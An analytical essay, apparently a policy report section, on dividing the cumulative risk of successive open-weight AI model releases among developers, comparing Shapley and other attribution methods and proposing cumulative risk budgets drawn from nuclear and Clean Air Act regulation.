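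Accidental harms may simply add up, for example if each release gives bad health advice to a different group of users. The total for A to D would then be 30, and all four methods would assign them 3, 6, 9 and 12. The methods give different results only when the effect of one release depends on which others exist.

Complementary models produce the opposite pattern from substitutes. Suppose model P is good at finding software flaws and model Q is good at turning flaws into working attacks. Each adds 3 units of risk alone, but together they add 10. If P is released first, in-order attribution assigns 3 units to P and 7 to Q. Leave-one-out attribution assigns 7 to each, because removing either one lowers the total from 10 to 3. These shares sum to 14, which is more than the total. Standalone attribution assigns 3 to each and leaves 4 units unassigned. The Shapley value is 5 for each, the average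 of the 3 units a model adds when released first and the 7 it adds when released second.

Leave-one-out attribution undercounts the total risk when models are substitutes and overcounts it when they are complements, while standalone attribution does the reverse. A real series probably contains both substitutes and complements, so these errors can cancel, and a sum that matches the total doesn't prove that the method suits the case.

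### Releases that later models depend on

Another possibility is that later models could not have existed without earlier ones. Suppose B's developer made B by training A further, C's developer built on B, and D's developer built on C. If A had never appeared, none of the others would have either. D still has a risk of 12, but v of D alone is now 0.

Ferey and Dehez (2016) analysed this structure in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, using accidents in which one person causes an injury and others in turn make it worse. The later damage would not have happened without the first. They use the Shapley value to divide each addition equally among the person who directly caused it and everyone earlier in the chain. If A, B, C and D each add 3, in that order, A's share is 3 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.75 = 6.25, B's is 3.25, C's is 1.75 and D's is 0.75.

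These are the earlier shares in reverse, even though the increases in risk and the formula are the same, because the assumption about what would have happened without A has changed. An evaluator should therefore record which releases derive from which before choosing a method. Many real cases will lie between the two assumptions, since a developer who couldn't build on an open model might have trained one from scratch a few months later.

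Ferey and Dehez also propose that each wrongdoer should pay at least the damage they would have caused alone and at most the extra damage their involvement caused. For P and Q these limits are 3 and 7, and the Shapley value falls halfway between them. In the running example, D's charge would have to be at least 12 and at most 3, which is impossible. Both limits can be met when harms build on each other, but not when models are substitutes. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, again use the Shapley value to assess each wrongdoer's contribution when a harm has more than enough causes.

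A division can also take fault into account. Ferey and Dehez describe an English case in which a bank's employee fell on its badly maintained forecourt and a hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The court held the bank responsible for the £53,945 of damage from the fall and 25% of the £112,008 of additional damage, a total of £81,947. It held the hospital responsible for the other 75%, or £84,006. Splitting the additional damage equally would have raised the bank's share to £109,949. Similarly, an evaluator could assign more than half of the step from 6 to 9 to whichever developer, C's or D's, had skipped worst-case testing. But the division would then reflect carelessness as well as added risk, and the record should show the two separately.

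### Why shares are a poor guide to decisions

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to measure what a person does by their share of what a group achieves. He imagined a hundred miners who will drown unless four people stand on a platform that raises their lift. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other lives alone. Four people are enough to save the miners, so the fifth should save the ten. Counting shares would wrongly favor keeping the fifth person on the platform, because each of the five would be credited with saving 20 lives, which is more than ten.

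Suppose a fifth developer is about to release model E, with a risk of 12. The Shapley shares would become 0.6 for A, 1.35 for B, 2.35 for C and 3.85 each for D and E. A government has time either to persuade E's developer to hold back or to improve defences enough to remove 1 unit of risk. If D is a full substitute for E, stopping E would leave the total at 12, while improving defences would reduce it to 11. The government would choose the less effective option if it treated E's share of 3.85 as the amount of risk that stopping the release would remove.

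Shares can also make an action look less important than it is. In another of Parfit's cases, all four available people must stand on the platform or a hundred will die, and one of them could save 50 others instead. That person's share of the hundred is only 25, but leaving would let 100 people die to save 50. Similarly, Q's Shapley share is 5, but withholding Q would prevent 7 units of risk if P is already available and no one else would publish a similar model.

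For a decision about one release, the evaluator should therefore compare the world with it to the world without it. This is leave-one-out attribution, adjusted for what rivals would do. A share, by contrast, divides a total that already exists. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish backward-looking responsibility for an effect that has occurred from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns an agent's power to affect what might happen.

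Parfit's warnings about small effects also matter for the decision. He imagined a thousand people each pouring a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which he can't notice, but together the thousand pints relieve severe thirst. In the same way, if a release raises the chance of being defrauded by one in a million for each of 100 million people, nobody will notice the change, but about 100 more people will be victims, so a developer who rounds the added risk down to zero is making an arithmetical mistake.

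Parfit made the same point about small chances. An engineer can't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, particularly if many components each carry that risk every day. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people shouldn't ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people, but finds Parfit's three main arguments for his account of these effects highly questionable.

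### Blame when no single release makes a difference

Comparing the total with and without one release works badly for judging past releases. Once D and E are both available, each at 12 units, removing any one release leaves the total at 12. Leave-one-out attribution therefore assigns zero to all five releases, although together they have added 12 units.

Parfit illustrated the same problem with a case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made the outcome worse, given what the other did. Parfit argued that each still acted wrongly because they belonged to a group that together caused harm. He defined the group as the smallest one whose members would all have had to act differently to prevent the harm, which excludes bystanders whose behaviour was irrelevant.

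Applying his definition to each step of risk in the original series gives the same groups as the airport game. All four developers would have had to hold back to prevent the first 3 units, but only the developers of C and D would have had to do so to prevent the step from 6 to 9. The Shapley value divides each step among the members of its group, while standalone attribution assigns the whole step to every member.

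Parfit later gave up his appeal to groups. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that considering the effects of single acts is always enough, provided that we judge people by what they had reason to expect. On this view, a developer who thinks a rival has a 20% chance of not matching its model is responsible for the expected difference its release makes, which was 0.6 units for D. Parfit accepted shares only where the average effect equals the marginal effect. In the running example, the average is 3 and A's marginal effect is 0, so shares would not meet this condition.

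The draft also denies that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. Two people who jointly murder someone don't each deserve half the blame of a single murderer. This is the best argument for standalone attribution. A sum of 30 is absurd as a measure of total risk, but the individual numbers can be reasonable if each measures how dangerous a release the developer was willing to publish.

Other philosophers still dispute the earlier view. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their effects, make no mistake by considering only the effects of single acts. Eggleston defends Parfit's appeal to groups but thinks it commits Parfit to giving moral weight to mere participation, which conflicts with his rejection of shares.

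A harm can have more than enough causes even when none of them is certain to produce it. Suppose three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system built determines what happens. Each developer has only a 10% chance of making its system safe enough to prevent disaster. The chance that at least one developer builds such a system is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is 0.9 × 99.2% = 89.28%. With two developers it would be 0.9 × 96% = 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

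| Method | First developer | Second developer | Third developer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-order | 72 | 14.4 | 2.88 | 89.28 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 8.64 |
| Standalone | 72 | 72 | 72 | 216 |
| Shapley value | 29.76 | 29.76 | 29.76 | 89.28 |

Each developer could truthfully say that dropping out alone would reduce the risk by less than 3 points, but if all three dropped out, the risk would fall by more than 89 points. The gap exists because the individual risks are so large. If each developer instead had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 points, almost exactly a third of the total. The calculation leaves out competition, which might make each developer more reckless as others join.

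Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, propose a way to blame a group even when no member could have changed the outcome alone. In their main example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish. A standard measure of individual blame gives each fisherman almost none, because he believed his choice would make almost no difference.

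Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the blame of the group. They ask how much less likely the outcome would have been if its members had coordinated, and reduce the answer according to what coordination would have cost:

Group blame = reduction in probability × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse, and the calculation uses whichever feasible alternative gives the most blame. For example, if developers could have agreed on limits that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 30% to 10%, at an extra cost of 25 when N is 100, the group's blame is 0.2 × (1 − 25/100) = 0.15. If coordination was practically impossible, the group's blame is close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern repeat this calculation for every subset of the group, then use the Shapley value to divide the blame among individuals.

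In the running example, suppose the developers could coordinate without difficulty, and measure risk in units rather than as a probability. D's developer alone could have prevented 3 units of risk, the developers of C and D together 6, the developers of B, C and D together 9, and all four 12. No group without D's developer could have prevented any. The Shapley shares are again 0.75, 1.75, 3.25 and 6.25. The Shapley value is always the same whether an evaluator considers the risk a set of releases would create or the risk a set of developers could have prevented.

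The results differ when coordination is limited. If only C's and D's developers were able to reach an agreement, they could have prevented 6 units of risk. D's share of the blame is then 4.5, C's is 1.5, and A's and B's are zero. On this account, nobody is to blame for the other 6 units.

### Objections to the Shapley value

The advantages of in-order attribution are mainly practical. The method uses only totals that actually occurred in the series, its charges sum to the total, and a developer knows its charge on the day of release. It also fits the usual practice of judging a release by its marginal risk. Its weakness is that a release's charge depends heavily on timing. If D had come out first, its charge would have been 12 and the others' charges would have been zero.

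The Shapley value removes the influence of timing by averaging over all orders of release, including some that could not have happened. D might have needed chips or research that didn't exist when A came out. One reply is that the orders are only a way of calculating, since in the airport game, dividing each step equally gives the same result without using any order. But that reply assumes order shouldn't matter, and a critic who thinks the first developer to cross a threshold bears special responsibility will reject the equal split as well.

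A compromise is to average only over the orders that were possible. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) cites one such variant, asymmetric Shapley values, which use causal knowledge to exclude some orders. Suppose A and then B had to come first, but C and D appeared within weeks of each other and could easily have come in either order. In the actual order, C and D each add 3. If D comes before C, D adds 6 and C adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 3 for A, 3 for B, 1.5 for C and 4.5 for D. If only the actual order was possible, this method gives the same result as in-order attribution. It is the most defensible version when release dates were partly a matter of chance, though someone has to judge which orders were realistic.

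A more serious problem is that the calculation requires a total for every possible set of releases. With n releases there are 2ⁿ sets, which is 16 for four releases and more than a million for 20. Totals are available for only a few of these sets, since nobody has observed, for example, a world with B and D but not A and C.

An evaluator needs far fewer estimates if risks combine in a simple way. If the most dangerous model sets the total, the evaluator needs only 20 risk estimates for 20 releases. If models interact only in pairs, the evaluator also needs 190 estimates of the extra risk from combining each pair. An evaluator could reasonably start by assuming that the most dangerous model sets the total, then study only the pairs that seem likely to complement each other.

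Sampling also reduces the computing needed when v is known, but it doesn't provide v itself. Tang and colleagues used the Shapley value to find out which actions by AI agents caused extreme events, such as market crashes, in simulated economies and social networks. In one test with 20 actions, they compared exact values with estimates from 1,000 random samples. The similarity between the two was typically above 0.99, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. This worked because they could rerun the simulation with some of the actions replaced by safe ones. For 20 releases, a thousand sampled orders would require about 20,000 values of v, and no panel of experts can supply that many estimates of what would have happened with only some of the releases.

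The Shapley value also changes the shares of earlier releases whenever a new one appears. E's arrival at 12 cuts D's share from 6.25 to 3.85, although D is as dangerous as before. P's share rises from 3 when it is the only release to 5 once Q is available, so P's developer is held responsible for another company's later action. Shares also change if a developer splits one release into several.

Any method that keeps old charges fixed gives something up. If the charges must also always sum to the current total, each new release has to be charged the whole increase, which is in-order attribution. If an evaluator instead fixed each release's Shapley share on the day it appeared, A's share would be 3 and B's 4.5, which together exceed their combined risk of 6 by 1.5. It makes sense to use in-order charges for the running account, because developers need to know their current charges, and to calculate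 Shapley shares at set dates if developers have to divide a cost. Each published share should include the date it was calculated.

Experts in law and economics disagree about whether the Shapley value also gives people the right incentives. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that it does, because the victim receives full compensation. Ferey and Dehez are more cautious, noting that the best incentives may require wrongdoers to pay more in total than the damage they caused, which is impossible when their shares must add up to that damage.

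### Applications to AI models

Nobody appears to have published a Shapley division of the risk from a series of open-weight releases, though economists have used the method to divide the risk of a financial crisis among banks. Murray and colleagues applied it to the factors behind cyber risk, such as the number of attackers, but not to individual models.

The closest example concerns coding ability. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (Armstrong, 2026) studies a system that learns which of 18 language models to use for each problem. Most of the models have open weights, including gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several versions of Qwen. The 18 models attempted 880 programming problems, with success rates from 6.8% to 80%. Armstrong compared the system's learned preferences with the models' Shapley values, which were easy to calculate exactly because the credit for each problem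 is split equally among the models that solve it.

The same approach could work for dangerous capabilities. Let v(S) be the number of test attacks that at least one model in the set S can carry out. If A can carry out the first 3 of 12 attacks, B the first 6, C the first 9 and D all 12, the shares are the same as in the airport game. If A can also carry out a thirteenth attack that the other three cannot, its share rises from 0.75 to 1.75. Recording only each model's overall level would hide this, since A would still look like a weaker version of D.

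Evaluators would need comparable worst-case results for each task. The method would miss attacks that require two models together, such as those that P and Q make possible, unless evaluators also tested the models in combination. It would also divide capability rather than expected harm, so an attack that could shut down a hospital would count the same as one that crashes a browser unless evaluators weighted attacks by the damage they could do.

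## Setting a cumulative risk budget and charging releases to it

A cumulative risk budget is a fixed limit on the total risk that a series of releases may add. An evaluator charges each release's added risk to the budget, and a release that would put the total over budget can't go ahead as planned. In the running example, with a budget of 10, releases A, B and C use 9. D would add 3, so it fails even though it passed the per-release limit of 4.

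The subtraction is easy. The hard part is choosing the terms of the budget, preferably before anyone has a release waiting for approval.

### The unit, the starting date and the ceiling

Expected harm per year is the best unit because the budget exists to limit harm. Capability scores are easier to measure, but an extra point may add far more harm at some levels than at others. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) links capability scores to harm for a single developer. In its invented example, experts choose the level of security that a model scoring 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, needs to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A budget for open releases could also set its ceiling in expected harm and use test scores to estimate how much of the budget a model would use. It couldn't rely on the developer's security, which no longer matters once the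 weights are public.

Someone also has to check the harm estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a test of whether expert reviewers are paying attention. The researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for those three, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. An evaluator could test the reviewers of a risk account the same way.

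Once A is public, its 3 units of risk recur every year. The budget therefore doesn't renew each January, as a spending budget would.

The starting date determines which releases count. If a government opens the account after B, when open models already add 6 units, and grants a budget of 10, the total could reach 16. The government could avoid this by charging A and B to the account at the start, which would leave 4 units for later releases. A government opening an account today would face the same choice about GLM-5.3 and every earlier model.

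The starting date stays fixed, but the no-open-release world is a hypothetical present that the evaluator has to keep re-estimating, and this creates a loophole. After C, risk is 17 in the actual world and 8 in the no-open-release world. Suppose closed models become easier to misuse. This raises the second figure to 10 but leaves the first unchanged, because attackers already prefer open models. The series now adds 7 units of risk instead of 9. D would bring actual risk to 20 and added risk to 10, which would fit the budget only because closed models had become more dangerous. A second ceiling, on risk from all sources, would close the loophole, and a ceiling of 18 would rule out D.

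Other industries set numerical risk ceilings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a US aviation standard under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers rarely commit to limits that are this easy to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below 25% for defining a risk tolerance that outsiders could verify.

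The ceiling also needs a margin for error. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting in Oxford, recommends safety buffers that match the likely measurement error and grow with the severity of the risk. If scores in the running example could be wrong by 1 unit, the evaluator would stop at 9, which would leave just enough room for C.

### Separate budgets for biology and cyber

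Under a single budget, a release can use up room intended for a different kind of harm. Suppose 6 of the 10 units are for biology and 4 are for cyber, and releases so far have used 5 biology units and all 4 cyber units. A new model that adds 1 unit of cyber risk would fit the combined budget but exceed the cyber limit. Whether that matters depends on why the limits differ. If hospitals and power grids can withstand only 4 units of cyber risk, unused room in the biology budget doesn't protect them.

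Separate budgets also make sense because the evidence is much better for cyber risk than for biological risk. Caputo and colleagues expect minor AI-enabled attacks to appear before major ones, because poorly defended systems are compromised first, and existing reporting systems will record many of these minor attacks. An evaluator can therefore compare a cyber budget with actual losses every year and correct it. There may be no such warning before a biological catastrophe, so the biological budget depends more on expert judgement and needs a larger buffer.

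The cyber and biology budgets can also use different units. Adding up the yearly losses in Murray and colleagues' attack scenarios would give a cyber budget in dollars a year. The biology budget could be an increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, the event used in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Keeping the budgets separate makes it possible to track both without putting a dollar value on a life.

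### What to charge each release

The in-order charge is the simplest. If the most dangerous model sets the total, a model with a risk of 7 released after C uses none of the budget, and one with a risk of 9.5 uses half a unit.

The charge should be open to correction after release. Tse and colleagues note that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm a model will eventually enable. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get past its safeguards. If new tests raise C's score from 9 to 10, the budget is used up. If they raise it to 11, the total exceeds the budget by 1, and because nobody can recall C, only better defences can bring the total back within the budget.

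The budget limits total risk however an evaluator divides that total among releases, as long as the evaluator compares the ceiling with the total and not with a sum of charges. In-order charges and Shapley values both sum to 12 with D included, so both would show that the budget had been exceeded. Leave-one-out charges would sum to only 3, so D would appear to fit easily. Standalone charges would reach 18 after C, so the evaluator would wrongly refuse C.

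An evaluator who never updates the Shapley values can also undercount the total risk. If the budget is 8 units, the complementary models P and Q would seem to use exactly that much, at 3 and 5 units, but together they add 10.

### Restoring budget when defences improve

If defenders cut the risk from every open model by a third, the budget has 4 units left after C instead of 1, and D fits. A cut of one-sixth would be enough, because it lowers the total including D from 12 units to 10, the size of the budget.

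If the account is kept in capability points, the evaluator would instead raise the ceiling from 10 to 15. The models' scores haven't changed, but a score of 15 now causes as much harm as a score of 10 did before. D's score of 12 then fits under the ceiling. Either adjustment works, but using both counts the same improvement twice. With a ceiling of 15 and every charge cut by a third, a model at 22.5 would pass and add 15 units of actual harm.

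A defence should earn credit only once it is working, and lose that credit if it later fails. If there is a 20% chance that the improvement lapses after D's release, the expected total is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 12 = 8.8. That is under 10, but if the improvement does lapse, the total is 12 and D is still on people's computers. Defences that depend on yearly funding or one government's support therefore deserve less credit than a permanent fix, such as repairing a software flaw on nearly every machine that has it.

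### Four ways to handle D

D's developer and whoever runs the budget have several options besides a plain refusal.

| Decision | Risk added by the series | Budget left | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse D | 9 | 1 | Users and researchers lose D's benefits |
| Release a version at level 10 | 10 | 0 | Others may restore the missing capability |
| Stage access and keep the weights private | 9 for now | 1 for now | D's full charge returns if the weights come out |
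| Release D after defences cut risk by a third | 8 | 2 | The total returns to 12 if the defences lapse |

A weaker version of D is attractive because many of D's uses may not depend on its dangerous abilities. But it has to stay at 10 after an adversary has fine-tuned it, and checking that requires tests at least as thorough as OpenAI's on gpt-oss. It would also use the last unit of the budget, while a version at 9 would use none and leave that unit for someone else. The developer should therefore have to show that the benefit of releasing at 10 instead of 9 justifies using the unit.

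Staged access delays the charge but does not itself reduce it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing safety frameworks specify what developers must do as capabilities grow but give little guidance on who may obtain them, and it proposes tiers of access to fill the gap. Under tiered access, security teams could use D to find and repair flaws while its weights stay private. The risk from hosted access counts toward the ceiling on all sources. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to achieve the one-sixth reduction D needs. Otherwise, the decision about D will be the same a few months later.

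Waiting for better defences is the only option in the table that eventually gives people the full model and keeps the total under 10. Raising the ceiling to 12 would also allow D's release, but the public would bear 2 more units of risk. A government may decide that D's benefits justify this, but it should announce the change as a decision to accept more risk, not as a technical correction.

### Nuclear plants have limits on each change and on the total

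The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a rule of this kind for reactors in Regulatory Guide 1.174 (third revision, January 2018). The rule applies when a plant's operator asks to change the conditions of its licence, for example to test a set of valves less often. The operator calculates how much the change would raise the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's core. The last column converts the limits to the running example by treating a frequency of 1 in 10,000 as 10 units.

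| Increase per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request | Equivalent in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the total | Below 0.1 |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 | From 0.1 to 1 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it | Above 1 |

On this scale the NRC would have turned away A, B and C as well as D, because each adds 3 units in a single step. A request also has to meet a second set of limits, ten times stricter, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early on. When an operator combines several changes in one request, it can't offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a decrease in risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. Under the same principle,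 a developer couldn't offset extra biological risk with a tool that improves cybersecurity.

Even the smallest changes could add up. A plant with a risk of 1 in 100,000 could make 90 changes that each add 1 in a million before its risk reached 1 in 10,000. The NRC therefore tracks them. Operators report the calculated effect of each earlier change that their risk model doesn't yet include, the equipment and procedures it affected, and any promises they made to justify it. As a plant approaches the limits, the NRC expects its operator to discuss the cumulative effect of past changes and the trend. The NRC says tracking can help show that an operator doesn't use risk analysis only to "systematically increase risk".

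The NRC acknowledges weaknesses in the guide. Following it is voluntary, its boundaries are deliberately approximate, and an operator can argue that unmeasured benefits justify a change that exceeds them. Risk models can't yet capture some influences, such as how well the organisation running the plant performs, and they handle the combined effects of several changes poorly.

A cumulative risk budget would be harder to apply to open-weight releases than to nuclear reactors. Engineers can build a reactor's risk model from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on bioterrorists. A plant operator can reverse a bad change or shut the plant down, whereas a developer can't recall released weights. The NRC's limits also apply to each reactor separately. A hundred reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of core damage, would together have about a 1% chance each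 year, and the guide sets no limit on that total. A budget for open releases has to cover the combined risk from all developers, who compete with one another and answer to different governments.

### The Clean Air Act's shared allowance

US air-quality law comes closer to a shared budget. In areas where the air is cleaner than national standards require, the Clean Air Act lets pollution rise only by a fixed amount, called an increment, above a baseline, and every new factory uses up part of the same increment. The U.S. Code (2013) requires state plans to ensure that pollution does not exceed the increments or the ceilings.

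*Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2006), the second part of a two-part article on the programme's first three decades, gives an example for small particles. Their increment in most clean-air areas is 17 micrograms per cubic metre, so if the baseline is 20, the ceiling is 37. If a monitor later reads 30, new pollution has used 10 of the increment and left 7. The remainder is calculated the same way for a budget of 10 with 9 used.

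Stensvaag found that in practice officials seldom measured or recorded a baseline, so they couldn't calculate a ceiling. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead used computer models of how pollution spreads to estimate how much of the increment each source had used, and did not check the results against monitoring data. A federal court ruled in 1979 that Congress had required monitoring partly as a check on the models. In 1996 the EPA proposed letting permit authorities waive the monitoring required before construction, arguing that years of effort had produced little of use. Stensvaag concluded that the agency ran the programme to maximise industrial growth.

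The EPA did have a reason to distrust monitors. The law lets states exclude some pollution from the total, such as temporary dust from construction, and monitor readings don't show which particles are exempt. If 6 of the 10 extra micrograms in the example are exempt, only 4 count and 13 remain. The ceiling has in effect risen from 37 to 43 without anyone deciding to raise it. An open-weight budget with exemptions for small developers or government laboratories could grow in the same way.

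The starting date caused trouble too. It is set when the first large polluter in an area completes a permit application, and Stensvaag (2005, first part) examined how random and chaotic the resulting dates are. States can change the date by redrawing the areas. In Stensvaag's example, an application in 1995 sets the date for all of Tennessee. When the state divides itself into counties in 2004, two of them get a new date of 1999, and officials have to reconstruct the air quality of five years earlier. Some pollution added between 1995 and 1999 would then become part of the baseline. The equivalent for AI would be to split a cyber budget into several narrower ones and start each from the models already available.

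It would also be dangerous to copy the EPA's usual practice of counting a factory's actual emissions, averaged over two years, rather than the larger amount its permit may allow. The agency recognised that factories could therefore increase their emissions without a new review. Similarly, a risk budget that counted only observed misuse of open models would miss later increases, since criminals may take a year to learn what a model can do. Charging each release for its worst-case capability avoids this problem.

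The programme's rule on revising state plans is well worth copying. Under current US federal regulations (eCFR), a state that revises its plan in a way that would worsen the air has to show that the revision won't violate an increment. By analogy, a government that stopped screening orders for synthetic DNA would have to charge the extra risk to the biology budget, just as if a developer had released a more dangerous model.

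A well-run version of the programme would still have advantages that a risk budget for open weights lacks. Officials can measure air pollution directly if they choose to, but no instrument measures the total risk from open models. Factories can fit filters or close, while developers can't fix or withdraw copies of a model that others have already downloaded. Pollution is also mostly local, so each area can have its own allowance, whereas a model published anywhere counts against everyone's budget.

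### Environmental review has no ceiling

The US National Environmental Policy Act takes a weaker approach. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations from 1978 extended this to cumulative impacts, including those of many individually minor actions by different people, which is almost exactly the problem of risk creep. But the Act sets no numerical limit, and the Supreme Court held in 1989 that it governs only the process by which agencies decide, so an agency can find that cumulative damage would be severe and still approve the project. The White House council that wrote the regulations withdrew them in 2025.

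A similar review of open releases would at least record the total. But even if the assessor reported that D raises it to 12, D's developer could still publish the weights.

### Proposals for AI

Several researchers have proposed risk budgets for AI, but mostly for one company or one system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* treats risk tolerance as a budget that a developer may allocate across its models' capabilities. A company that wants to focus on coding might assign more of its budget to cyber misuse and less to other risks. However, the proposal would not limit the total across companies, so four companies could each adopt a budget of 10, for a total of 40.

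In a memo, Caputo and colleagues describe a risk budget for each system. The developer estimates the system's risk, then chooses mitigations from a menu until the remaining risk is acceptable. In their example, one technique for refusing harmful requests makes it 10% harder to extract dangerous help and costs $500,000. This approach gives companies a reason to find cheaper safeguards, but users of open weights can remove refusals. Caputo and colleagues accept that if attackers can remove mitigations, extremely capable systems may be unacceptable whatever their developers do. They also note that society bears the combined risk from all companies, and that it is difficult to work out each system's share.

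Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, set a still narrower budget. They divide the risk of one deployed system among its data, hardware and models, update the estimates as the system runs, and change whichever component is using too much of the budget. This requires the developer to be able to observe the system continuously and alter it, and a developer who publishes weights gives up both abilities.

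*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) looks at the whole sector and borrows from the Basel rules, which require banks to hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of their assets. It scores each model by multiplying three quantities:

Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system so far. The score determines what safety buffers a deployment needs. Because the scale moves with the frontier, a model's score can fall even if the model doesn't change. If a model is half as autonomous as the leading system and a new leader is twice as autonomous as the old one, the first model's autonomy drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and its score halves. This measure may be sensible for directing attention to the riskiest systems, but a cumulative budget based on it would free up room whenever someone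 built a more dangerous system. A coordinator is also supposed to update a model's score when its reach changes, which is hard for weights that people run privately.

None of these proposals sets a ceiling for a series of open-weight releases by different developers. One of the unsolved problems listed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* is how to measure risk in a way that captures its accumulation across the whole field.

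A government could instead limit how fast the total may rise. An allowance of 3 units a year would let A, B, C and D through if they came out a year apart. Unlike with a per-release limit, developers couldn't get around it by dividing one large step into several small ones. It would also give defenders a predictable amount of time to prepare. But the limit has to apply to all developers together. If ten companies are each allowed to raise risk by 1% a month, the total can more than triple in a year. A rate limit alone also lets the total keep growing, by 30 units in a decade at 3 units a year. It works better as a supplement to the ceiling, to prevent one release from using the whole budget in a day.

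### The case against fixed standards

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline does not account for changes in the world and handicaps careful developers. Both objections also apply to a risk budget. The Forum adds that companies may be unable to keep to a fixed standard unless the whole industry or several governments adopt it.

A budget can have a fixed ceiling and still let evaluators openly revise the recorded total, which largely answers the point about a changing world. If a new terrorist group makes the existing open models more dangerous, the evaluator can raise the recorded total from 9 to 11 without changing the ceiling or the starting date. Caputo and colleagues similarly recommend reassessing released systems when new attackers or new ways of bypassing safeguards appear, and then adding mitigations. With open weights, those mitigations have to come from outside the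 model, so the revised total would mainly signal a need to strengthen defences.

Revision helps careful developers less. Suppose a company outside the scheme releases a model at 16. The account is now overdrawn by 6, and a strict rule would forbid every further release, even of a model at 5. A better rule would still allow releases that add nothing to the total. Careful developers could then publish models up to 16, as long as the new models substitute for existing ones and don't reach new attackers. They would still be at a disadvantage because they could never be the first to exceed the ceiling. The budget is meant to impose that restriction, and the Forum is right that a company is unlikely to accept it alone for long.

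Revisions can also bring back risk creep. A ceiling that rises from 10 to 12 for D, then to 15 for the next model, limits nothing. Unlike with a moving baseline, somebody has to announce and defend each increase, but the Clean Air Act's ceilings rose through exemptions and missing baselines that few people noticed. To make unnoticed increases harder, the account should show every past ceiling beside the current one and separate increases that reflect better defences from those that reflect a greater tolerance for risk. Revisions should happen on a fixed schedule, and never while a developer is waiting for a decision on a model that needs the higher ceiling.

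## How developers would respond to each scheme

If a charge costs a developer money or uses up room under a ceiling, it gives the developer a reason to change what it publishes, when it publishes and what it reports. A simple test of each scheme is to imagine a developer that wants to publish at the lowest possible charge.

### Splitting a release into steps

Suppose B, at 6, is the most dangerous open model and a developer has a model at 12. Releasing it directly would add 6, which exceeds the per-release limit of 4. The developer can instead publish a weaker version at 9, wait a week, and then publish the full model. Each release adds 3 and passes, and the total still reaches 12.

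A yearly limit for each developer wouldn't solve the problem, because the total permitted increase grows with the number of developers. If each may add 4 units a year, ten developers who take turns overtaking each other can raise the total by 40 in a year.

The effect of splitting a release on a developer's charge depends on the scheme. The table shows what D's developer would be charged in the running example if it published an extra model at 10.5 before D.

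| Method | D alone | Model at 10.5, then D | Combined charge after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-order | 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 0 and 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standalone | 12 | 10.5 and 12 | 22.5 |
| Shapley value | 6.25 | 3.1 and 4.6 | 7.7 |

Splitting a release in two doesn't change the developer's total in-order charge, because the two increases add up to the original one. Leave-one-out attribution rewards splitting, because removing D lowers the risk by less when the extra model remains. If the extra model were also at 12, both charges would be zero.

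Under the Shapley value, splitting increases the developer's total share because it now has two shares of most steps in risk instead of one. The other developers' shares fall, A's from 0.75 to 0.6, B's from 1.75 to 1.35 and C's from 3.25 to 2.35.

That penalty discourages D's developer from releasing a weaker model first. Yet a model at 10.5 gives defenders some warning of what D will be able to do, and Thinking Machines Lab recommends letting each release inform the next. If the record counts everything published on one day as a single release, the developer can avoid the penalty by holding back the weaker model and publishing both together. Counting each developer once, by its most dangerous model, would remove the incentive to bundle, because the charge would be 6.25 either way.

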